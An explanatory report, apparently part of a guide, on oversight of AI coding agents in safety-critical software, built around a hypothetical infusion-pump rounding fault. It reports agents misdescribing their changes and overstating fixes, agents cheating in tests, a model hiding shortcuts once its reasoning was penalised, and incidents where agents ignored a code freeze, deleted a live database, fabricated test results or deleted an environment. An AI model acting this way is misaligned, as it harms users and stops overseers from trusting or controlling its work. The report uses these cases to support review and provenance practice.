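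Some companies also calculate a risk score from past incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu et al., 2024) describes how Meta has used one to decide which changes to hold back. Meta trained a statistical model on earlier changes that had caused severe faults for users. Holding back the 10% of changes the model rated riskiest would catch 27.9% of those that cause severe faults, and holding back half would catch 84.6%. A language model trained for the task caught about one and a half times as many at the 10% level, or roughly 42%.

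Reviewing a random 10% of changes would catch only 10% of the harmful ones, so the score is a good way to decide what to review first. But more than half of the harmful changes would still fall outside the riskiest 10%, which matters when a product offers to approve changes below a risk threshold. A pump maker would also struggle to train such a model, since it should have very few serious incidents to learn from. The pump maker could use a risk score to add reviews beyond those the fixed rules require, but never to remove a required one.

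### Whether agents report their work accurately

Reviewers rely on the agent's description of a change, and most descriptions roughly match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a clear mismatch in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a smaller set that the researchers sorted by hand, the most common fault was claiming changes the agent had never made (45.4%). Another 22.0% left out significant changes, as the pump's summary did. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits.

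These figures probably understate the problem, because the automatic detector that Gong and colleagues used found only 55% of the mismatches that people had identified in a test sample. The detector compared the length of the description with the amount of code, checked whether the types of file mentioned had changed, and looked for wording that suited the kind of task. The pump's summary could pass all three checks, because it was false about one detail of the behaviour, which none of them tests.

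Presentation can also affect how quickly people act. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's Codex was the only one of five agents that often used headings and lists in its pull request descriptions. Developers merged 82.6% of its pull requests, the highest share, and the median time to merge or close one was about a minute. The researchers caution that Codex's changes may simply have been easier, and they didn't test whether the descriptions were accurate.

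Many false reports are honest mistakes, made when the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. Agents typically declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a fault. The next request then failed about twice as often, and agents seldom found the original fault later.

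In other reports, agents claim more than their own evidence supports. In one task from Heiner and colleagues, the agent had to make a dataset's fraud labels trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although it had left known problems in place. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired less but said what it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the real data. Opus's overstatement was enough to fail it under the benchmark's rules. The benchmark's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts.

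*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that two models overstated their results in write-ups of a longer task. Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Some agents also cheat, and some do so much more often than others. Gray Swan, a security startup, tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates in test scenarios don't predict how often an agent will cheat on pump software, but a gap this wide is a good reason to check a model's record before choosing it.

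Punishing an agent for admitting a shortcut can make its reports less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

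An integrator could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale. If it rejected every pull request in which the agent admitted to an untested case, then trained its own model on the merged requests, the training examples would contain few admissions, and the new model might learn to leave them out. The integrator should treat an admitted gap as work to finish and penalize only the gaps that the agent concealed.

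### What developers want their agents to do

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules describe intentions, so they are weaker evidence than tests. An integrator can still compare an agent's behavior with them and copy the useful ones into its own instructions for the agent.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct is the strictest about requiring agents to stop. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. If a safety test blocked the pump change, the agent would have to report that it couldn't finish rather than weaken the test. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

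The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on explanation than on fixed rules, though it keeps some rules for high-stakes cases. It also says that an agent should report failure rather than get round a safeguard. Because waiting for a person can delay work, it suggests that the model find a way to ask while it continues with other work, or make choices that people can easily reverse. It advises particular caution just before a destructive step. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does.

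All three approaches would favour a warning about the rounding, if the agent had recognised that it mattered. Microsoft's rule is the easiest to audit, because someone can check whether an agent broke a stated rule. But it gives no protection where no rule has been stated, as with rounding in the pump's code. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance could cover that case, but it depends on the agent's judgement about what is important, which testing has repeatedly shown to be weak.

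### A disclosure note for the pump change

In a good note, the agent reports what changed and what nobody has checked, so that a person with the right knowledge can see a mistake even if the agent has not detected it.

Software should fill in as much of the note as possible. A script can list the tests that ran and check whether a file is on the company's list of dangerous code. Another script can run the old and new versions of the routine on thousands of limits and print every case where the cap differs, which would reveal the new rounding even if the agent had overlooked it. The agent can then add its assumptions and questions. The note below omits an overall confidence score because a reviewer might skim the change if the score were high.

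| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Accept dose limits in milligrams an hour as well as millilitres an hour |
| Behaviour changed beyond the task | The old routine rounded every limit down to a motor step. The new one rounds to the nearest step. |
| Example | A limit of 0.08 mg/h at 0.5 mg/ml equals 0.16 ml/h. The old cap would be 0.1 ml/h and the new cap is 0.2 ml/h. |
| Assumption | Rounding to the nearest step is acceptable. The code doesn't explain why limits rounded down. |
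| Checked | All existing and new tests pass, but none uses a limit that needs rounding. |
| Not checked | Limits between two motor steps or below the first; a missing or zero drug concentration; behaviour on a real pump |
| Possible harm | Overdose. This routine is on the list of code that always needs a person's approval. |
| Question for the owner of the dosing code | Must a converted limit always round down? |
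| Status | Stopped. Do not merge before the owner has answered. |

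## Recording which code an agent wrote and who checked it

The disclosure note helps a reviewer decide whether to merge the pump change. If the pump injures a baby three years later, an investigator will need a provenance record, a lasting account of what produced the code, what instructions it was given, and who checked the code. By then the developer may have left the company and the agent provider may have retired the model.

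### What an investigator will ask

| Question | What the answer would settle about the pump |
|---|---|
| Which model and version wrote the code, and with what settings? | Whether other routines from the same version may round the wrong way |
| What instructions did the agent have? | Whether anyone asked for new rounding, or told the agent that limits must round down |
| Which lines did the agent write? | Whether the faulty line came from the agent at all |
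| What did a person change afterwards? | Whether a developer introduced the fault or missed a chance to remove it |
| Which checks ran, and with what results? | Whether any test used a limit between two motor steps |
| Who approved the change, and on what evidence? | Whether the reviewer saw the requirement and the old routine, or only the agent's summary |

No format in common use answers all six questions, so a manufacturer has to combine several.

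### Commit trailers

Git, the version-control system that most developers use, stores a message with every commit, or saved change. A trailer is a labelled line at the end of that message. The message below is invented except for the `Assisted-by` line, which is an example from the Linux kernel's documentation.

```
Accept dose limits in milligrams an hour

Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@example.com>
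Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
```

`Co-authored-by` credits an additional author, and some coding agents add it automatically. `Assisted-by` names an AI tool and its model, followed by any analysis programs used. `Signed-off-by` is a person's statement that they have the right to submit the code.

A trailer proves only that whoever wrote the message included it. A developer can delete the agent's line before saving the commit, or credit an agent that never ran. Later changes to the message are harder to hide because Git calculates each commit's ID partly from its message, so editing the message changes the ID.

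A trailer also covers the whole commit. If the agent wrote the capping routine and the developer corrected one line before committing it, the trailer doesn't show who wrote which line. Copying a commit to another branch normally keeps its message, but combining several commits into one can lose the trailers. Pasting the routine into another file doesn't copy the trailers.

### Line-level records

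Cursor's *Agent Trace* is an open specification for recording which files or lines came from an AI model. A record for the pump might look like this, in shortened form:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "3f1c...",
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "7be2..."},
  "files": [{
    "path": "dosing/cap.c",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the saved session)",
      "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "(model and version)"},
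      "ranges": [{"start_line": 40, "end_line": 58,
                  "content_hash": "murmur3:9f2e..."}]
    }]
  }]
}
```

An Agent Trace record can, for example, attribute lines 40 to 58 of a file to a particular model and link them to the session in which the agent wrote them. Morph's *Agent Trace*, a vendor's guide, says the contributor can also be recorded as human, mixed or unknown. The link is useful only while the session exists, so the manufacturer should save its own copy of the session.

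Line numbers change as people edit a file. If an agent wrote lines 40 to 58 and someone adds two lines near the top, the agent's code moves to lines 42 to 60. A tool can still find it by looking up the commit that introduced each line and then the record for that commit. If a developer corrects the rounding on one line, the history attributes that line to the developer and the other 18 to the agent. But an automatic formatter can make every line in the file appear to come from the person who ran it.

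The content hash, a short code calculated from the text, helps identify the routine after someone moves it to another file, because identical text gives an identical hash. Renaming even one variable changes the hash. Murmur3, the method in the example, was designed for speed, not security, so a matching hash is weak evidence that nobody deliberately tampered with the code.

Two tools store their records differently. *agentdiff 0.1.30* connects to the main coding agents and writes a signed record for each commit, with the model, the line ranges and an excerpt of the prompt. An earlier version's code gives each record its own ID, because combining or reordering commits changes the commit IDs. *agent-trace CLI* shares its records through Git notes, which are attachments to commits. An ordinary copy of a repository doesn't include the notes, so a supplier could hand over its code and accidentally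 omit the records.

A signature shows that someone with the right key vouched for a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record can still be false. If the key is on the developer's laptop, the developer can sign a false record, so a company server should collect the data and sign it.

Adoption still seems to be early. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's April technology review, reported early interest from teams that wanted to trace AI-written changes and rated the specification as worth assessing. There is no good figure for how many companies use it.

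### Signed build records

The formats above describe source code, but hospitals install a finished program. A signed build record connects the two. The most common arrangement has three parts:

- in-toto is a format for signed statements about steps in making software.
- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build should contain and how well the company must protect the build.
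- Sigstore provides signatures tied to an identity, such as a work account, and lists them in a public log.

```
{
  "subject": [{"name": "pump-4.2.bin", "digest": {"sha256": "9c1f..."}}],
  "predicateType": "(SLSA provenance, version 1)",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "resolvedDependencies": [{"digest": {"gitCommit": "7be2..."}}]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "release-server"}}
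  }
}
```

This statement ties the program file `pump-4.2.bin` to the exact commit from which the release server built it. It identifies the file by its SHA-256 hash, which is designed for security, so if anyone alters a single character of the program, the file no longer matches the statement. An investigator can therefore take the software from the pump on the ward and find its source code.

Someone who controls the release server can still sign a false statement. SLSA's higher build levels make this harder by keeping the signing key away from the build. GitHub and the package registries npm and PyPI all support signed build records, so the method is much more established than Agent Trace.

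These records show that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change, as Farrag and Saber point out. SLSA has since partly filled that gap with version 1.2, from late 2025, which added levels for source code. The highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change. The pump's developer and reviewer would have met that requirement and still missed the rounding. A build record also doesn't show which lines an agent wrote, and if a developer pastes the routine into another product, that product's build record won't show that the routine came from the pump.

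### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, much like the ingredients on a food packet. US law has required one for new internet-capable medical devices since 2023. SPDX and CycloneDX are the main formats. An entry in CycloneDX can be as short as this:

```
{"type": "library", "name": "unit-convert", "version": "2.1.0"}
```

If researchers find a fault in `unit-convert` 2.1.0, the manufacturer can search its lists to see which pumps contain that version. The lists are less useful for the capping routine, which is a few lines inside the pump's own software and has no separate entry. If the agent had copied those lines from a public library without installing it, the library would probably be missing from the lists too.

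Nobody can tell from the list alone whether it is complete. A signature shows who issued the list, and comparing it with the finished program can reveal some omissions. A manufacturer could add a note that an agent wrote a component, but the hospital would have to trust that the note was accurate.

### What open-source projects require

Some open-source projects have public rules about AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, only 118 of which had an AI policy. Of those policies, 78% let contributors use AI, 74% required a person to be involved, and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A record based on disclosure depends on contributors' honesty. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) states that most projects have banned or heavily curtailed AI-written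 contributions, but Hora and Robbes's figures support that only if every condition counts as a curtailment.

The bans rest largely on legal doubts. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which imitates computer hardware in software, followed in June 2025 because its developers doubted that anyone could certify the legal origin of generated code. Fedora, another version of Linux, decided in October 2025 to allow AI assistance. It holds the contributor accountable and requires disclosure when a tool wrote a significant part of the contribution.

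Linux kernel developers introduced an `Assisted-by` tag in early 2026 to disclose AI help with patches. In July Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to `Assisted-by: LLM`, because naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and almost no information to reviewers. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated that change and noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied with `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which also lists what the AI did.

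On 8 October, a meeting of about 30 Linux kernel developers agreed to drop the requirement to disclose AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the disclosure tag, though one maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors hadn't read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash.

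At that rate, a missing tag is almost no evidence that a change was made without AI. Suppose AI helped with half of the 18,533 changes, or about 9,267, and all the tagged changes were among them. Then 7,383 of the 16,649 untagged changes, or 44%, would be AI-assisted. A reviewer who saw no tag should lower the estimated chance that AI was used only from 50% to 44%.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, said that what matters is whether contributors understand their code. The developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the project should still state what it expects, even if some people ignore it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported on 16 October that the removal was not yet final, but the current version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag. It still requires a human submitter to review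 all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. It also tells AI assistants that fix bugs to state what they could not build or test.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but people at the meeting suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether a defect came from AI-written code. That is true, because the cover letter isn't saved in the code's history by default. But a tag on 10% of changes could rarely have shown this either.

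A pump maker is better placed than the kernel's maintainers to record which code an agent wrote. It controls the computers its employees use, so software can create the record without relying on anyone to disclose their use of AI. It should be more careful about bought or open-source components. A project's ban on AI does not prove that none of its code was written by AI.

Hiding the use of AI can also damage a project. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reports that most contributors to GZDoom, software for running the game *Doom*, left to start a rival version after a developer used AI-generated patches without saying so. According to the article, the dishonesty angered people more than the use of AI did.

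### Whether disclosure changes how reviewers judge code

Developers who hide their use of AI may be right to expect a penalty. In Gai and colleagues' study of a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. In 13 experiments covering various kinds of work, Schilke and Reimann found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, software engineers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-generated.

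*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found no such penalty among 447 Microsoft engineers. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The page showed the author as either a junior or a very senior engineer, and the commit message stated whether the author had used AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so any consistent difference in ratings had to come from the labels or from chance.

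Disclosing AI use lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06, which rules out a penalty as large as the one in the Chinese company. A senior title raised ratings of competence by 0.18 standard deviations and ratings of the code by 0.15, though the code was identical.

Familiarity with AI could explain why the studies disagree. At the Chinese company, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used it to write code. Some of the Microsoft participants may also have overlooked the disclosure. The researchers didn't check directly whether they had noticed it, but reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 on code without it, so at least some had read it.

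The experiment measured ratings and the number of comments. Three of the code samples contained a total of eight planted bugs, but the results don't include how many the reviewers found, so they can't show whether an AI label affects how well people review code. The label also described a person who had used AI, and reviewers may react differently to code that an agent wrote with little supervision, as the earlier experiment with machine-labelled patches suggests.

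For a pump maker whose staff all use agents, this is fairly good evidence that disclosure won't harm its developers' reputations. The result on seniority is a reason to hide the author's job title from the reviewer until the decision is final. The record can still store the author's name and role for an investigator.

### Recording the process

Some researchers want to record everything the agent did. Farrag and Saber describe a proposal by Rhodes and Kang for a "proof of execution", which combines a contract that states what the agent may do, a tamper-evident log of events, and the information needed to replay the run.

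For the pump, the contract might allow the agent to edit only the dosing folder and require it to run every test before opening a pull request. The log would list each command and file change. Each entry could include a hash of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry would break the chain and reveal the tampering. A program would then check the log against the contract.

This would give an investigator much better evidence than a trailer. It would confirm, for example, that the agent had opened the old routine before rewriting it. But the faulty pump change would pass, because the agent stayed in the right folder and ran the tests. The proof doesn't show whether the contract was good or whether a person verified the result.

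Other proposals concern the consequences of having no record. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut in the code creates later, and "provenance debt" applies the same idea to missing records. In *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, De La Cruz (2026) analysed research and public commentary and warns that companies that adopt AI mainly for speed can accumulate hidden technical debt and gaps in accountability. The comparison with debt is useful but slightly understates the problem, because a company can usually fix technical debt by rewriting the code, but it can't recover the agent's instructions once every copy of the session is gone. The remedy is to block the merge until the record is complete.

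### Privacy, cost and blame

A saved session can contain passwords, patient data from a fault report, or an employee's careless remarks. Even the model's name can be confidential. On the kernel mailing list, Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes kernel developer Theodore Ts'o, who pointed out that some contributors may be using unreleased products. Sigstore's public log can also expose names and email addresses, though a company can run a private one.

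The manufacturer can remove passwords and patient data from the session, note each removal, and limit access to people investigating a fault. It should remove the data before signing the session, because any later deletion breaks the signature. These steps reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, which is a good reason to save full sessions only for code that can hurt someone.

Keeping these records takes little time or storage if software does most of the recording. Suppose the company makes 500 changes a year to such code, and recording each one takes six minutes of a person's time and 20 megabytes of storage. That comes to 50 hours and 10 gigabytes a year. Keeping the records readable for decades will probably cost more than storing them.

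Employees may reasonably fear that a record will help someone blame them. Farrag and Saber cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for how the person nearest a failure can take the blame for it despite having had little power to prevent it. A record that contains only the reviewer's name encourages this. The record should also list whoever set the task, chose the agent's settings and decided how much time the reviewer had.

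Records can provide evidence in a company's favour, such as a careful test or a reviewer's calculation. A record that a server signed on the day of the change is much more convincing than one written after an injury. A company might keep no records because a court can order it to disclose them, but it would then lose this evidence too.

An "AI-written" label will also become less useful as agents write more of the code. Suppose agents wrote 1,900 of the 2,000 changes in a manufacturer's records, and the manufacturer discovers that one model version tends to round in the wrong direction. With only the label, it has to search all 1,900 changes. If the records also name the model version, and that version wrote 120 of them, it has to search only those 120. The kernel's developers dropped the model name because it didn't help them review patches, but it may be the most useful field in the record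 for a manufacturer planning a recall.

### A minimal record for the pump change

In this version, the agent stopped and asked about the rounding. The owner of the dosing code said that limits must round down, and the developer corrected the routine before review. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Record 0417; commit 7be2; released in pump software 4.2, file hash 9c1f |
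| Requirement | The pump must never exceed a drug's maximum dose rate |
| Model and agent | Example-Model, version of 14 August 2026; Example-Agent 3.2; high effort |
| Instructions | Task: "Let hospitals enter limits in milligrams an hour." Full session and standing instructions saved, with hashes |
| Written by the agent | `dosing/cap.c`, lines 40–58, starting from commit 52aa |
| Changed by a person | Line 52: rounding changed from nearest step to down, by A. Ruiz |
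| Question and answer | "Must a converted limit always round down?" Yes: J. Okafor, owner of the dosing code |
| Tests | Limit 0.16 gives a cap of 0.1; limit 0.06 gives zero and the pump refuses to start; a missing or zero concentration gives an error. All pass. M. Lind worked out the expected answers without seeing the code. |
| Test on a real pump | Limit 0.16, rate of 0.2 entered: the pump rejected it |
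| Not checked | Pumps with the older motor unit; release 4.2 excludes them |
| Evidence the reviewer used | Requirement, old and new routines, test results; own calculation: 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 0.16, so the cap must be 0.1 |
| Approval | S. Meyer, 3 November 2026, after 45 minutes; did not set the task |
| Agent settings | Chosen by the head of software, P. Novak; agent approvals switched off |
| Storage | Signed by the company's record server; kept as long as anyone can bring a claim over the pump |

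Software can fill in most of this record, as with the disclosure note. The reviewer should write the entry about her evidence herself before she clicks "approve", because a template would insert "requirement checked" whether or not she had looked. If an engineer later edits the routine or copies it into another product, that change gets its own record, linked to this one.

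## Investigating failures of AI-written code

Suppose the agent had never asked about the rounding, the faulty routine had reached the wards, and the hospital now reports that a baby received an overdose. The company has to find out what happened while other pumps are still in use, and a hurried repair could destroy the evidence.

### From the ward back to the change

The company should make the pumps safe before explaining the fault. Hospitals could go back to the previous software, but that would also undo a few hundred other changes, some of which may have removed other hazards. Until a corrected version is ready, the company could instead tell hospitals not to use the pumps for limits below 1 millilitre an hour. The routine rounds up by at most half a motor step, or 0.05 millilitres an hour, so the excess is at most 5% for limits of 1 millilitre an hour or more. A doctor has to decide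 whether a 5% excess is tolerable.

Reporting deadlines run during the investigation. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a serious injury. EU rules allow 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health. The company should report what it knows by the deadline and correct the report later.

New software may overwrite the event log on the baby's pump, which shows the rates the nurse entered, so a technician copies the log and the installed program before anyone updates the pump. The company also stops automatic deletion of agent sessions, test results and review comments. On the same day, it asks the agent provider to keep its own copy of the session and the model version that wrote the code.

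Investigators then look for the change that introduced the fault. They reproduce the fault on another pump by setting a limit of 0.16 and entering 0.2. If the update contains 300 changes, they build the software as it stood after the first 150 and repeat the test. If the pump accepts the rate, the fault was already there and they search the first 150 changes; otherwise they search the last 150. Each further build halves the range, so nine builds are enough. This search, which Git provides as the `bisect` command, finds the change that made the fault appear. The faulty code may be in an earlier change, because a faulty routine can go unused until another change starts calling it.

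The provenance record shows whether the agent or a person wrote the line. To find out why the agent chose that rounding, investigators can repeat the task 50 times with the same model version, instructions and starting code. If the agent rounds to the nearest step in 40 runs, the company has good reason to search everything else that version wrote for the same error. If that number drops to 2 when someone adds a comment explaining that limits must round down, the missing comment probably contributed to the fault, and the company can add it.

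Finally, investigators go through the checks in order and ask why each one let the fault through. They keep asking until they reach something the company can change.

| Check | Why the fault passed | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | It didn't mention rounding | Why did no comment or design document give the rule? |
| Tests | No limit fell between two motor steps | Who chose the limits, and had they seen the hazard analysis? |
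| Pull request summary | It described the capping as unchanged | Why did no tool compare the old and new behaviour? |
| Review | The reviewer didn't work through a low limit | How many other changes did she have to review that day? |
| Verification of the whole product | The testers used adult doses | Who left newborns out of the test plan, and why? |

### Why "an AI wrote it" is not a cause

A finding about cause should show the company what to change. Saying that an AI wrote the code doesn't explain why this routine was wrong, because the same agent may have written dozens of correct ones for the same update. A new employee could have made the same mistake for the same reason, and banning agents wouldn't have supplied the missing comment or a test with a newborn's limit.

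It can still matter that an AI agent wrote the code. One model version may repeat an error in many places, or agents may produce changes faster than reviewers can read them. These explanations are more specific than blaming "AI", and investigators can test them by rerunning the task or by comparing reviewers' workloads on the days when faults passed review.

Investigators also need to distinguish faulty code from an agent's destructive action on a live system. Faulty code normally goes through tests, review and release, so several people have a chance to stop it, but if they miss it, it can cause harm for months. An agent with access to a live system can delete data in seconds, without a pull request for anyone to review. The investigation then has to focus on who gave the agent that access and which actions needed a person's approval. At the pump company, an agent with a password it should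 not have had could delete the provenance records without changing the pump's software.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted the live database of an application that SaaStr was building with Replit, a service for creating software from plain-language instructions. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes reports that SaaStr had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated instructions 11 times in capital letters. The agent reportedly kept changing code and deleted the database despite the freeze. It also reportedly created 4,000 fictional users and false test results.

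According to Navneet and Chandra, Replit had not separated the agent's working area from the live system, the agent had more permissions than it needed, and no person had to approve critical operations. Replit accepts that its agent deleted the data. It blames poor separation of development data from live data, according to Hall's (2026) summary in *AI code quality*, and now separates them by default. The customer got the data back but had to deal with the disruption, and Replit's chief executive offered a refund.

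The agent's own statements were poor evidence. Its message to the customer that a rollback wouldn't work was false. An investigator shouldn't record its later explanation, that it had "panicked", as a finding. Navneet and Chandra argue that a log of prompts and responses is not enough after such an incident, because the responses may be false. They suggest tamper-proof records or logging by a trusted third party. The database's list of the commands it received would also be much better evidence than the agent's account.

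### The disputes over Amazon's outages

In December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder and based on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

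An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, a problem it says can happen with any developer tool. In a rebuttal reported by GeekWire, the company attributed the misconfiguration to user error and said the disruption affected one service in one region.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kiro may well have chosen to delete the environment, but it could do so only because its access was too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that this check was missing. Customers lost access to the tool, though Amazon says it received no inquiries about the interruption. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident involving AI tools. Several employees confirmed it, Amazon calls it "entirely false", and public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

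The dispute over Amazon's online shop is harder to assess. In March 2026 the website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out or see prices, and an outage tracker received more than 22,000 reports (Fortune, 2026). Amazon attributed the failure to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

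A briefing note for an internal meeting that month listed "novel GenAI usage" among the factors contributing to recent incidents, but did not name the incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note. The later version omitted the earlier version's reference to AI-assisted changes, according to a second Fortune (2026) article.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one engineer's error spread too far. An investigator should record the inaccurate advice, the outdated wiki and the systems that let the error spread, since better advice might have prevented the error and tighter limits would have contained it.

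It is unclear whether the incident involving the wiki was the six-hour outage, so this evidence is not enough to attribute that outage to AI. The outage inconvenienced shoppers, and Amazon and the businesses that sell through its site presumably lost sales.

### A wrong price on a lending platform

Losses at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform, are a closer parallel to the pump because the fault was in the code itself. Moonwell's borrowers deposit one kind of token as security for a loan in another. In February 2026 the platform began using a new price calculation for cbETH, a token whose value follows that of the cryptocurrency ether. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and the calculation should have multiplied that figure by the price of ether in dollars. It skipped this step and valued a token worth roughly $2,200 at $1.12.

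Automated traders could then repay about a dollar of someone's debt and take a whole token in return. Borrowers lost their deposits, and the platform had about $1.78 million in loans with nothing left to secure them. A test that compared the calculated price with the market price would have caught the error.

Moonwell described the fault as a mistake in how it had set up the price. The dispute over AI's role began because the public repository credited Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. That credit is a commit trailer, which doesn't show who wrote the faulty line. Krum Pashov, the security auditor who drew attention to the credit, said an experienced developer could have made the same mistake.

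### Two November failures with no known link to AI

On 13 November 2026 the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that instability had spread through 17 of the 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports. Three days before the stop, the agency had expanded its new AI planning system, SMART, to the whole country.

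The timing raised suspicions, but officials and the system's maker denied any connection. Ortutay and Funk (2026) explain in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that SMART only makes recommendations for people to consider.

The latest findings concern network equipment. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, reported on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, that replacing a copper line with fibre had made the problem worse, and that a "flooding" of messages had overwhelmed the network. PBS News' *Duffy expected to testify in Senate hearing* (2026) instead attributes the failure to the bad installation of a new router. According to Chappell's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the head of the FAA told a House committee on 1 December that a contractor had inadvertently triggered the ground stop while trying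 to solve a network problem.

These accounts differ over how much blame belongs to the equipment and how much to the people installing it, and L3Harris has an obvious interest in the answer. The inquiry may not be over. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told The Washington Post that there was no final determination. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* points out that the design also had a weakness, because the backup communications used the same network.

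Microsoft's cloud office services had failed worldwide the day before, for about 24 hours. The company's explanation changed as it learned more. On 13 November it blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and said the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes a preliminary report that traced the defect to a software fix from July. Microsoft had load-tested the network only on older, weaker hardware that was less susceptible to the fault. At the peak of the outage, more than 80% of servers of the affected type had stopped responding.

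The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, identifies a hidden defect in Windows that three conditions together exposed: part of the server capacity was out of service, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. It attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report had attributed it to an unrelated issue the day before.

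The finding most useful to a pump maker is that the tests left out the conditions in which the fault appeared, because the pump's tests had the same weakness. Anyone who blamed AI on the first day could have missed this. Microsoft is not known to have said who wrote the July fix or whether AI helped, but the lack of a statement is no reason to assume that it did.

### Why the absence of recalls is weak evidence of safety

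No known public recall notice or injury report traces harm to code written by AI. This is limited reassurance, because recall notices don't have to state who or what wrote the code. The FDA's recall database has categories of cause such as "software design", and US car makers have to describe a defect and name the supplier of a faulty part. Neither system has a field for code written by an agent. If the pump maker recalled its pumps, the notice could accurately describe a rounding error in the dose limit without mentioning that an agent wrote the code.

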